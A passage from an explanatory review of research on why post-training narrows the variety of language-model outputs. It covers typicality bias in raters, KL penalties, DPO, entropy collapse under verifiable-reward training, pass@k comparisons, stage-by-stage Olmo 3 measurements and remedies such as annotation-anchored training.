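The results on open-ended requests were mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on real chat prompts and scored it on a separate set with a different reward model. The better version of their method scored 1.60, against 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard algorithms, and its responses fell into an average of 4.6 distinct kinds, against 4.0 and 3.9. But training with any of the three reduced variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, from 0.22 to 0.19. In a search for drug molecules, the method found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules on average, but their structures weren't consistently more varied. Treating the good answers a model already samples equally doesn't necessarily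 lead it to new ones.

### Raters who like familiar text

Narrowing can also begin with the people who compare responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suspected that raters favour text that seems familiar and easy to read, even when a less usual response is just as good. Psychologists have found similar preferences in other settings. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and model the reward as

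R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where R_true is how good the response really is and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's log probability serves as the measure of familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives a tuned probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^γ × exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several responses are equally good, tuning raises their reference probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Suppose a reference model tells three equally funny jokes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is twice β, so that γ is 3. The cubes are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, which rescale to about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.5 to 1.5, although no rater thought the first joke was funnier. Without the bias, equal rewards would not make the original imbalance worse.

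Zhang and colleagues measured the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and checked whether the response with the higher log probability per token was also rated more helpful. It tended to be. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with probabilities from the GLM 4.5 base model.

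This is good evidence of a correlation, but equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer response may also be more predictable. The inference from this measurement to mode collapse is weaker, because the theory uses the log probability of a whole response while the measurement uses the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for a response of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). With an α of 0.57 and 200 tokens, the exponent is only 1.03 when β is 0.1, but 3.9 when β is 0.001. So typicality bias could be a major cause of narrowing when the penalty is weak (small β) but a minor one when it is strong.

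### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes and the probability of each. They reason that a narrowed model still gives the most typical response to each kind of request, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. When they asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", the three stories they print were all about a woman called Elara vanishing from her partner's home. The new prompt produced stories about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at his turntables.

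In a test on poems by Tülu 3 with 70 billion parameters, the base model scored 45.4% for variety of meaning. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% when asked directly for a poem and about 30%, two thirds of the base model's level, when the prompt also asked for probabilities. Tuning had evidently made varied responses hard to get with an ordinary request, but had not removed them from the model. In other tests, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the probability prompt as smaller ones.

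Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. Human raters scored how different pairs of jokes were, from 1 to 4. Direct requests averaged 1.83, requests for a plain list 2.93, and requests for a list with probabilities 3.01. The list alone accounts for nearly all of the gain on jokes, though the probabilities added more on poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two kinds of list on simple questions with many right answers. With 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities, covering 93.8% against 92.4%.

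### Does the KL penalty protect variety?

The 2023 reply to janus, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, gives a reason the KL penalty might protect variety. If two distributions have a small KL divergence, their entropies can't differ by much, so penalizing the divergence should limit the change in entropy. The reply adds that this limit might be too loose to matter in practice.

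The argument holds if the penalty is strong compared with the differences in reward. In the rainy-afternoon example, the effective number of answers starts at 1.96. If the reward for bread is higher by 0.1, tuning reduces that number to 1.94 at β = 1, 1.64 at β = 0.1 and 1.03 at β = 0.02. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the penalty rules out mode collapse, because the optimum gives every response a probability above zero if the reference model does. The proof is correct, but no user will ever see a response with a probability of one in 10⁴³.

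A tuned model can also collapse completely onto one kind of response with only a small KL penalty. If the reference model produces that kind with probability p, and the tuned model produces nothing else but otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, the KL divergence is −ln p. If one in a thousand of the reference model's stories ends at a wedding party, making every story end there gives a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for the whole story. At a β of 0.02 the penalty is 0.14, so the change would improve the tuning objective even if the reward model scored wedding stories only 0.2 higher. A story of several hundred tokens has hundreds of nats of entropy and, as the reply argued, could keep nearly all of it even if every story ended at a wedding party.

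A KL penalty also can't restore any variety that supervised fine-tuning has already removed from the reference model's answers, because the penalty only keeps the tuned model close to that model.

### When the reward model is wrong

The exponential factor also makes errors in the reward model dangerous. For example, the reward model might overrate by 0.5 a strange response that the reference model would produce once in a million attempts. With β at 0.1, the response's probability relative to ordinary responses grows by a factor of 148, and it stays very rare. With β at 0.02, the factor is about 72 billion, and the model produces almost nothing else. This is the extreme form of reward overoptimisation, which produced the garbled summaries that janus described.

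Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the less extreme form in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring human opinion throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As a language model moved further from its starting point, its score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose and then fell. The curves followed simple formulas whose constants changed smoothly with the size of the smaller reward model, and increasing that size allowed more optimisation before the large model's score fell.

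The KL penalty didn't help much in that study. It raised the score from the smaller reward model at a given distance from the starting point, but not the score from the large one, so it had about the same effect as stopping early. The study measured quality, not variety, and used one artificial set-up with models that are small by current standards. Its results suggest that developers can forecast how far it is safe to optimise, provided they can measure true quality at some point during training.

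### What differs in DPO

DPO starts from the same optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), turned the formula round so that the reward becomes β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The constant is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels out, leaving a loss that depends only on the language model:

−ln σ(β × [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

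Here w is the preferred response, l is the other one, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With unlimited data and perfect training, DPO would reach the same distribution as RLHF, with the same exponential narrowing and the same effect from typicality bias.

With real data, the penalty is weaker than it looks. Datasets often contain a single judgment per pair, so the loss is computed as if the preferred response would always win. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, and no finite gap minimizes it. With β at 0.1, the loss is still 0.095 after the odds of w over l have grown ten-billion-fold, so widening the gap further would still reduce it. In a 200-token response, a small change per token is enough to produce that much growth. In practice, developers limit the gap by stopping training.

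The loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses, so the probabilities of both can fall as long as the worse one falls faster. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which nobody has rated. In RLHF, the model keeps producing new responses during training and the reward model scores them, so a strange response that becomes common at least gets a score. Neither method prevents narrowing. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the variety of Tülu 3's poems fell from 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 10.8% after DPO.

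### Entropy falls when a program checks the answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes the human raters, and with them any taste for familiar text, but the models still narrow. Many training runs of this kind use a weak KL penalty or none. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

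advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group

If two attempts out of eight are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and the tokens of the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*What Broke & Why* describes the result as a feedback loop. Reinforcing successful attempts concentrates the model's probability on them, so it explores less and finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even narrower set. Cui, Zhang and colleagues measured this loop in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Without measures to prevent it, entropy fell sharply early in training and performance then levelled off. They fitted the relation

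performance = −a × e^H + b

where H is the entropy and a and b are constants for a given model and training set. Performance can't rise above b − a, its value when the entropy reaches zero. Their models were in effect trading entropy for accuracy, at a rate regular enough for the researchers to forecast the ceiling.

Developers want some of this loss. If a model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time, by another 10% of the time, and otherwise produces varied nonsense, removing the nonsense lowers its entropy even if the model still favors the first method three to one. The loss becomes a problem when training keeps reinforcing steps that were already nearly certain. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages, and *UloRL* (2025) narrows this down to tokens that the model already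 predicted with high probability in correct attempts. In its experiments, leaving those tokens out of the updates made entropy rise during training instead of fall.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reviews work finding that a higher sampling temperature during training only delays the fall in entropy. *Revisiting Entropy* also finds that the runs that lost the most entropy had the worst calibration, so a model's growing certainty during this kind of training is a poor sign that its answers are right.

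### Do base models catch up?

A narrower model may do better on a first attempt and worse over many attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance of solving three fifths of the problems and no chance of solving the rest.

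| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 60% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained on maths problems, and ran similar tests on programming and on questions about images. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them on every maths test as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

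Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model had simply guessed the final number by luck over many attempts. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to school maths problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them validly. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly raised the probability of solutions the base models could already produce, based on this evidence and on the probabilities that base models gave to the trained models' solutions.

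The formula for the optimum can't explain why the trained models would fall behind. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, perfect training raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem the reference model can solve, so pass@k should rise for every k. A fall must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the limited number of samples, or the use of one network for all problems, which means a habit learnt on some problems can worsen answers to others. Collapse by construction and the loss of pass@k are therefore separate findings, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

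*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two kinds of reply to Yue and colleagues. Some researchers judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, and find that reinforcement learning makes correct reasoning more common. Others report that longer and more carefully controlled training lets models solve problems they could not solve before. The first is compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues found, since they also saw more correct solutions per attempt. The second contradicts their broader conclusion, because it would mean that the limit comes from particular training runs, not from reinforcement learning itself.

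Cai and colleagues ran three maths tests on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points on average, so the range of solvable problems hardly changed. However, *The Choice of Divergence*, another ICLR paper from 2026, describes falling pass@k as frequent and proposes replacing the reverse KL penalty. The size of the loss evidently varies between models and training methods.

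To widen the range, Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked ten problems it rarely solved and ten it never solved. A teacher model wrote out worked solutions, and they fine-tuned the model on those 20 examples before running reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models' level. The worked solutions addressed the problem of zero advantages, because training can reinforce correct answers once the model sometimes produces them. But the new methods came from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can extend what a model can solve, so the gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found those solutions alone.

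## Where variety is lost in training, and whether larger models lose more

Researchers who measure variety after each stage of post-training disagree about which stage removes the most, with some finding the sharpest drop at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and others at direct preference optimization (DPO). Two versions of Olmo 3 were trained with the same methods in the same order but lost variety at different points, which suggests that the training examples explain part of the disagreement. The examples may also help explain why a large tuned model often varies less than a small tuned one, even when the large model's base version varies more.

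### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from one base model. The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct line answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the researchers tested each line after every stage. Six other versions, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

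Each version answered prompts from 15 collections, which covered summaries, programming, maths, instructions, stories and contested topics. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, usually with about 500 prompts per collection, and removed the Think models' reasoning so that only the final answers counted. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

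| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The two lines end with almost the same amount of variety. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model contain the equivalent of about 3.4 different answers, while 16 from either finished model contain about 1.8. On story prompts, this number falls from 6.9 to 2.6. But the finished models' stories were probably much better, since GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

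All versions ran at temperature 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The lower temperature reduced the base model's embedding distance by about 11%, so the recommended setting would have made the losses of variety look slightly larger.

### Two teachers or several

Both lines used SFT, so the method alone cannot explain why Think lost so much more variety at that stage. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples. Two models with related training, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote all of Think's examples, and a model that imitates two similar teachers learns a narrow range of answers. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so more variety remained for DPO to remove. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a program will do, Think lost 60% of the base model's variety at SFT and 8% at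 DPO, while Instruct lost 9% at SFT and 63% at DPO.

However, Instruct's developers started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. Think had already lost most of its variety by then, and further training on the broader examples restored some of it. SFT can therefore also increase variety, and Instruct's 38% is the loss that remained. But we cannot conclude from the study that the number of teachers caused the difference, because the two lines are not independent and their examples also differ in whether they contain reasoning.

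Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested the effect of the examples more directly. They fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories. Some sets covered 5, 14 or 48 topics, and others had 8, 12 or 23 kinds of narrator, such as a pedant or a hopeless romantic. The method and the number of examples stayed the same. After ordinary SFT, models trained on sets with more varied topics or narrators also wrote stories that varied more in those respects.

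Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, also found that models fine-tuned on model-written text keep a broader range of output when that text comes from diverse sources. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) even presents fine-tuning as a way to fix mode collapse.

Differences in training examples could explain why other studies find that variety is lost mainly at other stages. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that DPO reduced variety much more than SFT did, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little further effect. In the Tülu 3 poems discussed earlier, SFT removed 54% of the base model's variety and DPO another 22%. Both results concern creative writing, so a difference between creative writing and maths can't explain why they disagree.

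The measured effect of training on variety also depends on the measure used. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) as evidence that the reward step causes collapse in creative tasks, but in that study the effect of each step depended on whether variety was measured in single tokens or whole outputs. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions and explained their choices. After instruction tuning, a model could become more certain of its choice while the vocabulary of its explanations became more or less varied, depending on the model and the measure.

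Training on broader examples may only delay the loss of variety, since Think and Instruct ended at nearly the same level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the examples determine when a model loses variety and how suddenly, but not how much it keeps in the end. They expect that raising the final level will require a different training objective, which fits the argument that the usual objective favours a few high-reward responses. But these are only two model lines, and they share part of their training, so they are weak evidence for a fixed minimum.

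### Does written reasoning narrow the answers?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think models give similar answers because they reason before answering. They inserted an empty reasoning section into the output, which made the models answer immediately. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and conclude that training had built the loss of variety into the models' parameters.

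Their own figures contradict this for summaries. When the finished Think model summarised Reddit posts without reasoning, its embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. On one set of news articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model. But the Reddit summaries also got much worse, with the judge preferring them to human-written references 12.5% of the time, down from 38%. Some of the regained variety may therefore come from summaries being bad in different ways. For stories, removing the reasoning raised embedding distance from 0.20 to 0.25, still far below the base model's 0.54. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reasoning imposes a template on the plot. On maths and programming, removing the reasoning changed variety little or reduced it, so the conclusion holds better there.

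### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right ones?

Suppose a base model attempts a sum 16 times, gets it right eight times and gives eight different wrong answers. If a tuned model gets it right all 16 times, its answers are much less varied, but users have lost nothing. Less variety is a loss only if the correct answers also become more alike.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all answers and among correct answers only. The last column of the table is the drop in distance among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers, calculated from their figures for the base model and the finished Instruct model.

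| Test | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

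Karouzos and colleagues summarise the split with slightly different figures, such as 83% for IFEval and 57% to 64% for maths. For MBPP they report that 38% of the fall is real narrowing, but based on their table, 38% appears to be the share due to removed errors. A separate comparison of program structure supports this reading. On a scale from 0 to 1, the structural difference between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct, while on HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

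The measure only covers problems that a model answers correctly at least twice. The base model rarely solves HumanEval problems, so its average may come mostly from the easiest ones, and the two models' averages may not cover the same problems. Stories can't be marked right or wrong, so the split can't be applied to creative writing, where a loss of variety probably matters more.

The split also helps in judging RL-Zero's 93%. Most of these models kept their variety partly because they had changed so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of school maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and the judge rated their stories about level with the base model's. One version was trained for longer on code, which raised its first-attempt HumanEval score from 1.6% to 66.5%. The variety among its correct HumanEval answers fell from 0.12 to 0.07, but a score for all answers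 would not have shown this, because the variety among all of them rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44.

A lack of variety among correct answers also makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on school maths from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model trained on maths and Think without its reasoning, which each solved about 49% of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common answer raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the other model.

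### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that larger tuned models vary less. The benchmark has 1,100 requests that people would answer in many different ways, 100 written by the researchers and the rest taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty tuned models answered each request ten times at temperature 1.

Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names, for example, counted as one answer. The researchers judged 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to sort the rest of the answers. The model agreed with the researchers on 79% of the other 100 pairs, so the counts are approximate.

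Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 requests they had written. They suggested names including Oolong, Teazle and Greg for a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains. GPT-4o's five printed suggestions were three versions of "Silver Mist", plus "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist".

| Models | Average number of different answers in ten |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | 5.7, 3.3, 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2: 1B, 3B | 6.7, 5.1 |
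| Llama 3.1: 8B, 405B | 5.2, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3: 70B | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 2.7, 2.9 |

Variety generally falls with size, but GPT-4o gave a slightly wider variety of answers than its smaller version, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama gave a wider variety than the 70-billion-parameter one. The Llama models come from three releases, which may have had different post-training. In both releases that include two sizes, the larger model's answers varied less, which makes it more plausible that size reduces variety.

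A small model may also give varied answers because many of them are bad. To allow for this, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues imagined a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality score u, from 1 to 10. For ten answers, the total is

utility = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) × Σ 0.8^(i−1) × u_i

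where the sum covers only new answers and i is an answer's position in the sequence. A model that gives the same excellent answer ten times, with a quality of 8, gets 1.8. A model that gives ten different mediocre answers, each with a quality of 4, gets 4.0. The formula puts a high value on novelty, but even so, the smallest Llama got only 2.8, behind the 8-billion-parameter version with 3.8. In Gemma 2, the smallest model still did best.

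*No Single Best Model for Diversity* found a similar peak at middle model sizes on a set of 100 requests. Larger models gave fewer unique answers but better ones, and the best combination of variety and quality came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion.

The larger models had not lost the ability to produce different answers. When Zhang, Diddee and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. Telling the models in advance to be original helped only a little. Repetition may be welcome for some requests. GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers printed in the paper about the best car of 2023, and a buyer might prefer that to a random choice.

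### Stories from base models and their tuned versions

*NoveltyBench* included no base models, so it could not show whether the larger models had varied less before tuning. Springer and colleagues compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3, 14 and 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. They asked the tuned models for a story beginning "Once upon a time" and gave the base models those words to continue.

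Another language model then described each story with a single word for each of eight attributes:

- a summary of the story
- the main character's name
- the location
- the genre
- the narrative structure
- the cultural or mythic background
- the kind of world
- the dominant imagery

Springer and colleagues computed the entropy of the words for each of eight attributes and averaged the results. The method is crude, because "forest" and "woods" count as different places while two very different stories set in a forest count as the same. But it measures content that readers notice, such as names and settings.

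In both families, story variety increased with size in base models but decreased in tuned ones, so the gap between them widened. Some of a base model's variety comes from poor or irrelevant stories, so the gap overstates how much useful variety tuning removes. But such stories probably don't explain why the gap widens with size, because larger base models should produce fewer of them.

To test whether the tuned models had more variety than an ordinary request brings out, Springer and colleagues also had them brainstorm ideas before writing, or write 2, 8 or 32 stories in one response with an instruction to make them different. Writing several stories together helped most, but no method made the tuned models as varied as the base models. In Qwen2.5, variety still fell with size under every method. In Llama 3, it stayed roughly constant across sizes when the models wrote several stories together,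 so the larger Llama models may need more prompting to show their variety. That would fit the earlier finding that larger models gain more variety when a user asks for several answers with their probabilities.

### Why a larger model might narrow more

Springer and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a response has both content and wording. If z stands for the content, such as the setting and plot, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is

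P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible contents. Developers mostly want SFT to change the second factor, which covers how well the model writes a given story. But ordinary training also pulls the first factor towards the examples. If the examples contain only a few kinds of story, a model that fits them closely will tell only those.

Suppose a base model uses ten plots equally often, while the fine-tuning examples use only two of them, each half the time. Suppose also that fine-tuning moves a small model's probabilities halfway to those of the examples, and a large model's 90% of the way.

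| | Probability of each plot in the examples | Probability of each other plot | Loss on the choice of plot | Effective number of plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Small model afterwards | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 6.8 |
| Large model afterwards | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 3.0 |

The large model fits its fine-tuning data more closely, which lowers its loss, the usual measure of performance, but also makes its stories less varied. In pretraining, a larger model also fits its training text more closely, but that text is extremely varied. The same improvement in fit may therefore make a larger model more varied in pretraining and less varied in fine-tuning.

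Springer and colleagues tested two predictions of this account, and both held. Models with a lower loss on unseen fine-tuning examples produced less varied stories, across different model sizes, training settings and amounts of data. More fine-tuning examples also reduced variety. If new examples are as narrow as the old ones, they only help the model fit a narrow set more closely. Instruct's partial recovery in the Olmo 3 study is compatible with this because its later examples were broader. The evidence linking model size to narrowing is weaker, because the researchers inferred the link from the correlation between fit and variety.

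### Choosing the content before writing

If this explanation is right, developers could keep the base model's choice of content and change only how the model writes. Springer and colleagues' method, annotation-anchored training, works as follows:

1. Before pretraining, another language model labels each passage with short tags for things like its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to write the tags and then the passage.
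2. In fine-tuning, each response comes with its own tags, but the model gets no training on predicting them. It learns to write a good response to suit the tags, while its habits in choosing tags should stay close to those from pretraining.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes its own tags and then a response to match. The system discards the tags and shows the user only the response.

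An ordinary fine-tuned model began its story with a girl called Alice, who had "a heart as vast as the ocean". For one of its stories, the annotation-anchored model first produced tags for Baghdad and a character named Mir Hussein, then wrote about a young woman following a shadowy figure with that name.

For this experiment, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models in three sizes. The scores are average entropies over the eight story attributes.

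| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

If the scores are in bits, as some other entropies in the paper are, the largest base model's 8.56 corresponds to about 380 equally likely words per attribute. Ordinary SFT leaves about 120 and the new method about 315. The method closes 85% of the gap in scores between ordinary SFT and the base model at the largest size, but only 73% at the smallest and 56% in the middle. Most of the benefit disappeared when the models skipped the tags. Adding tags only in fine-tuning also helped little, raising the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 6.64 to 7.06.

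Accuracy hardly changed on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the largest models averaged 62.3% with the new method and 62.4% without it. With GPT-5.4 as the judge instead, the annotation-anchored stories were still more varied, but their advantage at temperature 1 was half as large (8.10 against 7.39), so the 85% figure depends on which model assigns the labels.

Labelling the pretraining text took about three days on a machine with eight high-end processors, compared with two days to pretrain the 2.5-billion-parameter model on the same hardware. Developers could reuse the labels for much larger models, where labelling would add relatively little to the total computing time. The added time would matter more if later training undid the benefit. Springer and colleagues stopped after SFT, and preference tuning could still make a model favour a few kinds of response.

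### How much of this is due to size?

Companies often tune models of different sizes on different data or for different uses, so comparing released models cannot isolate the effect of size, even when each tuned model is measured against its own base model. The models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves are better for this, because they all had the same kind of pretraining data and the same fine-tuning examples.

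In those models, the decline is much less clear. The base models became slightly more varied with size, but after ordinary SFT the scores on stories stayed almost flat at 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88. The gap between base and tuned models grew from 1.38 to 1.83, then shrank to 1.68. The results suggest that the tuned models gained no variety from being larger, but not that they lost any. These models also span only 0.6 to 2.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.5 to 72 billion in Qwen2.5, so the decline might only appear over a wider range. A convincing test would fine-tune much larger base models from one family on identical examples.

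The finding about base models may not apply to other tasks. When West and Potts asked for random numbers, the larger Llama base model's answers were further from an even spread than the smaller one's. A larger model might produce more settings for a fairy tale and still choose the number 7 more often. Springer and colleagues used other kinds of prompts for the models they trained themselves, but they compared released base and tuned models only on stories with one fixed opening.

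These studies also provide little evidence about the leading models of 2026. *NoveltyBench* tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Springer and colleagues' comparison used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Newer models were post-trained differently, often with much more reinforcement learning, and their developers rarely publish the models' sizes or release the base models. Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse stories show that repetition persists in recent small models, but not whether it gets worse with size.

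### Different settings, same emotional arc

A method that preserves variety by one measure may not preserve it by others. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined how stories open and how their emotions develop. Both became less varied even when the researchers used post-training methods designed to preserve diversity. Their preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies hidden patterns in the preference signal.

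For example, a reward model might give slightly higher scores to stories that begin with the weather and end in a reconciliation. A model trained on those scores could then set one story in Baghdad and another on a spaceship, with new characters in each, and still open every story with rain and close it with an embrace. An embedding model might rate the stories as very different, and tags for topic and location would not prevent the repetition.

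## Whether answers survive rewording and errors can be foreseen

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger and more heavily tuned models keep their answers when a user rewords a question, and whether people can foresee their mistakes. These models were right more often, and their answers changed less with rewording. But they still made mistakes on questions people find easy, and they often gave a wrong answer where an older model would have given none.

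### Thirty-two models and 15 wordings

The study covered three model families. Nine of the tuned models had a base model with the same pretraining, which helped the researchers separate the effects of tuning and size.

| Family | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Four sizes of GPT-3 | Three versions of text-davinci, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of GPT-4 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Four sizes of LLaMA and three of Llama 2 | The same three sizes of Llama 2, tuned for chat |
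| BLOOM (BigScience, an open research project) | Six sizes, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters | The same six sizes, fine-tuned on many tasks |

Each model answered questions from five sets. For each set, the researchers chose a feature that matched people's sense of what makes a question hard.

| Set | Questions | Task | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
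| Anagram | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | Obscurity of the city in the question |
| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings of difficulty |
| Transforms | 730 | Edit or reformat information, such as an agenda | Length of the text and amount of change |

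They then used a survey to convert these features to a common 0-to-100 scale that estimates the percentage of people who would fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97.

Every question came in 15 wordings, taken from or inspired by sources such as textbooks, exams and websites. The models ran at temperature zero, so differences between answers to the same question came from its wording, not random sampling. A program classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses include refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question.

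| | In larger models | In tuned models compared with base models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | More | More |
| Stability under rewording | Higher | Higher |
| Avoidant responses | Fewer | Far fewer |
| Wrong answers | More in base models, no fewer in tuned ones | More |
| Match between errors and human difficulty | No clear improvement | Worse |

### Mistakes on easy questions

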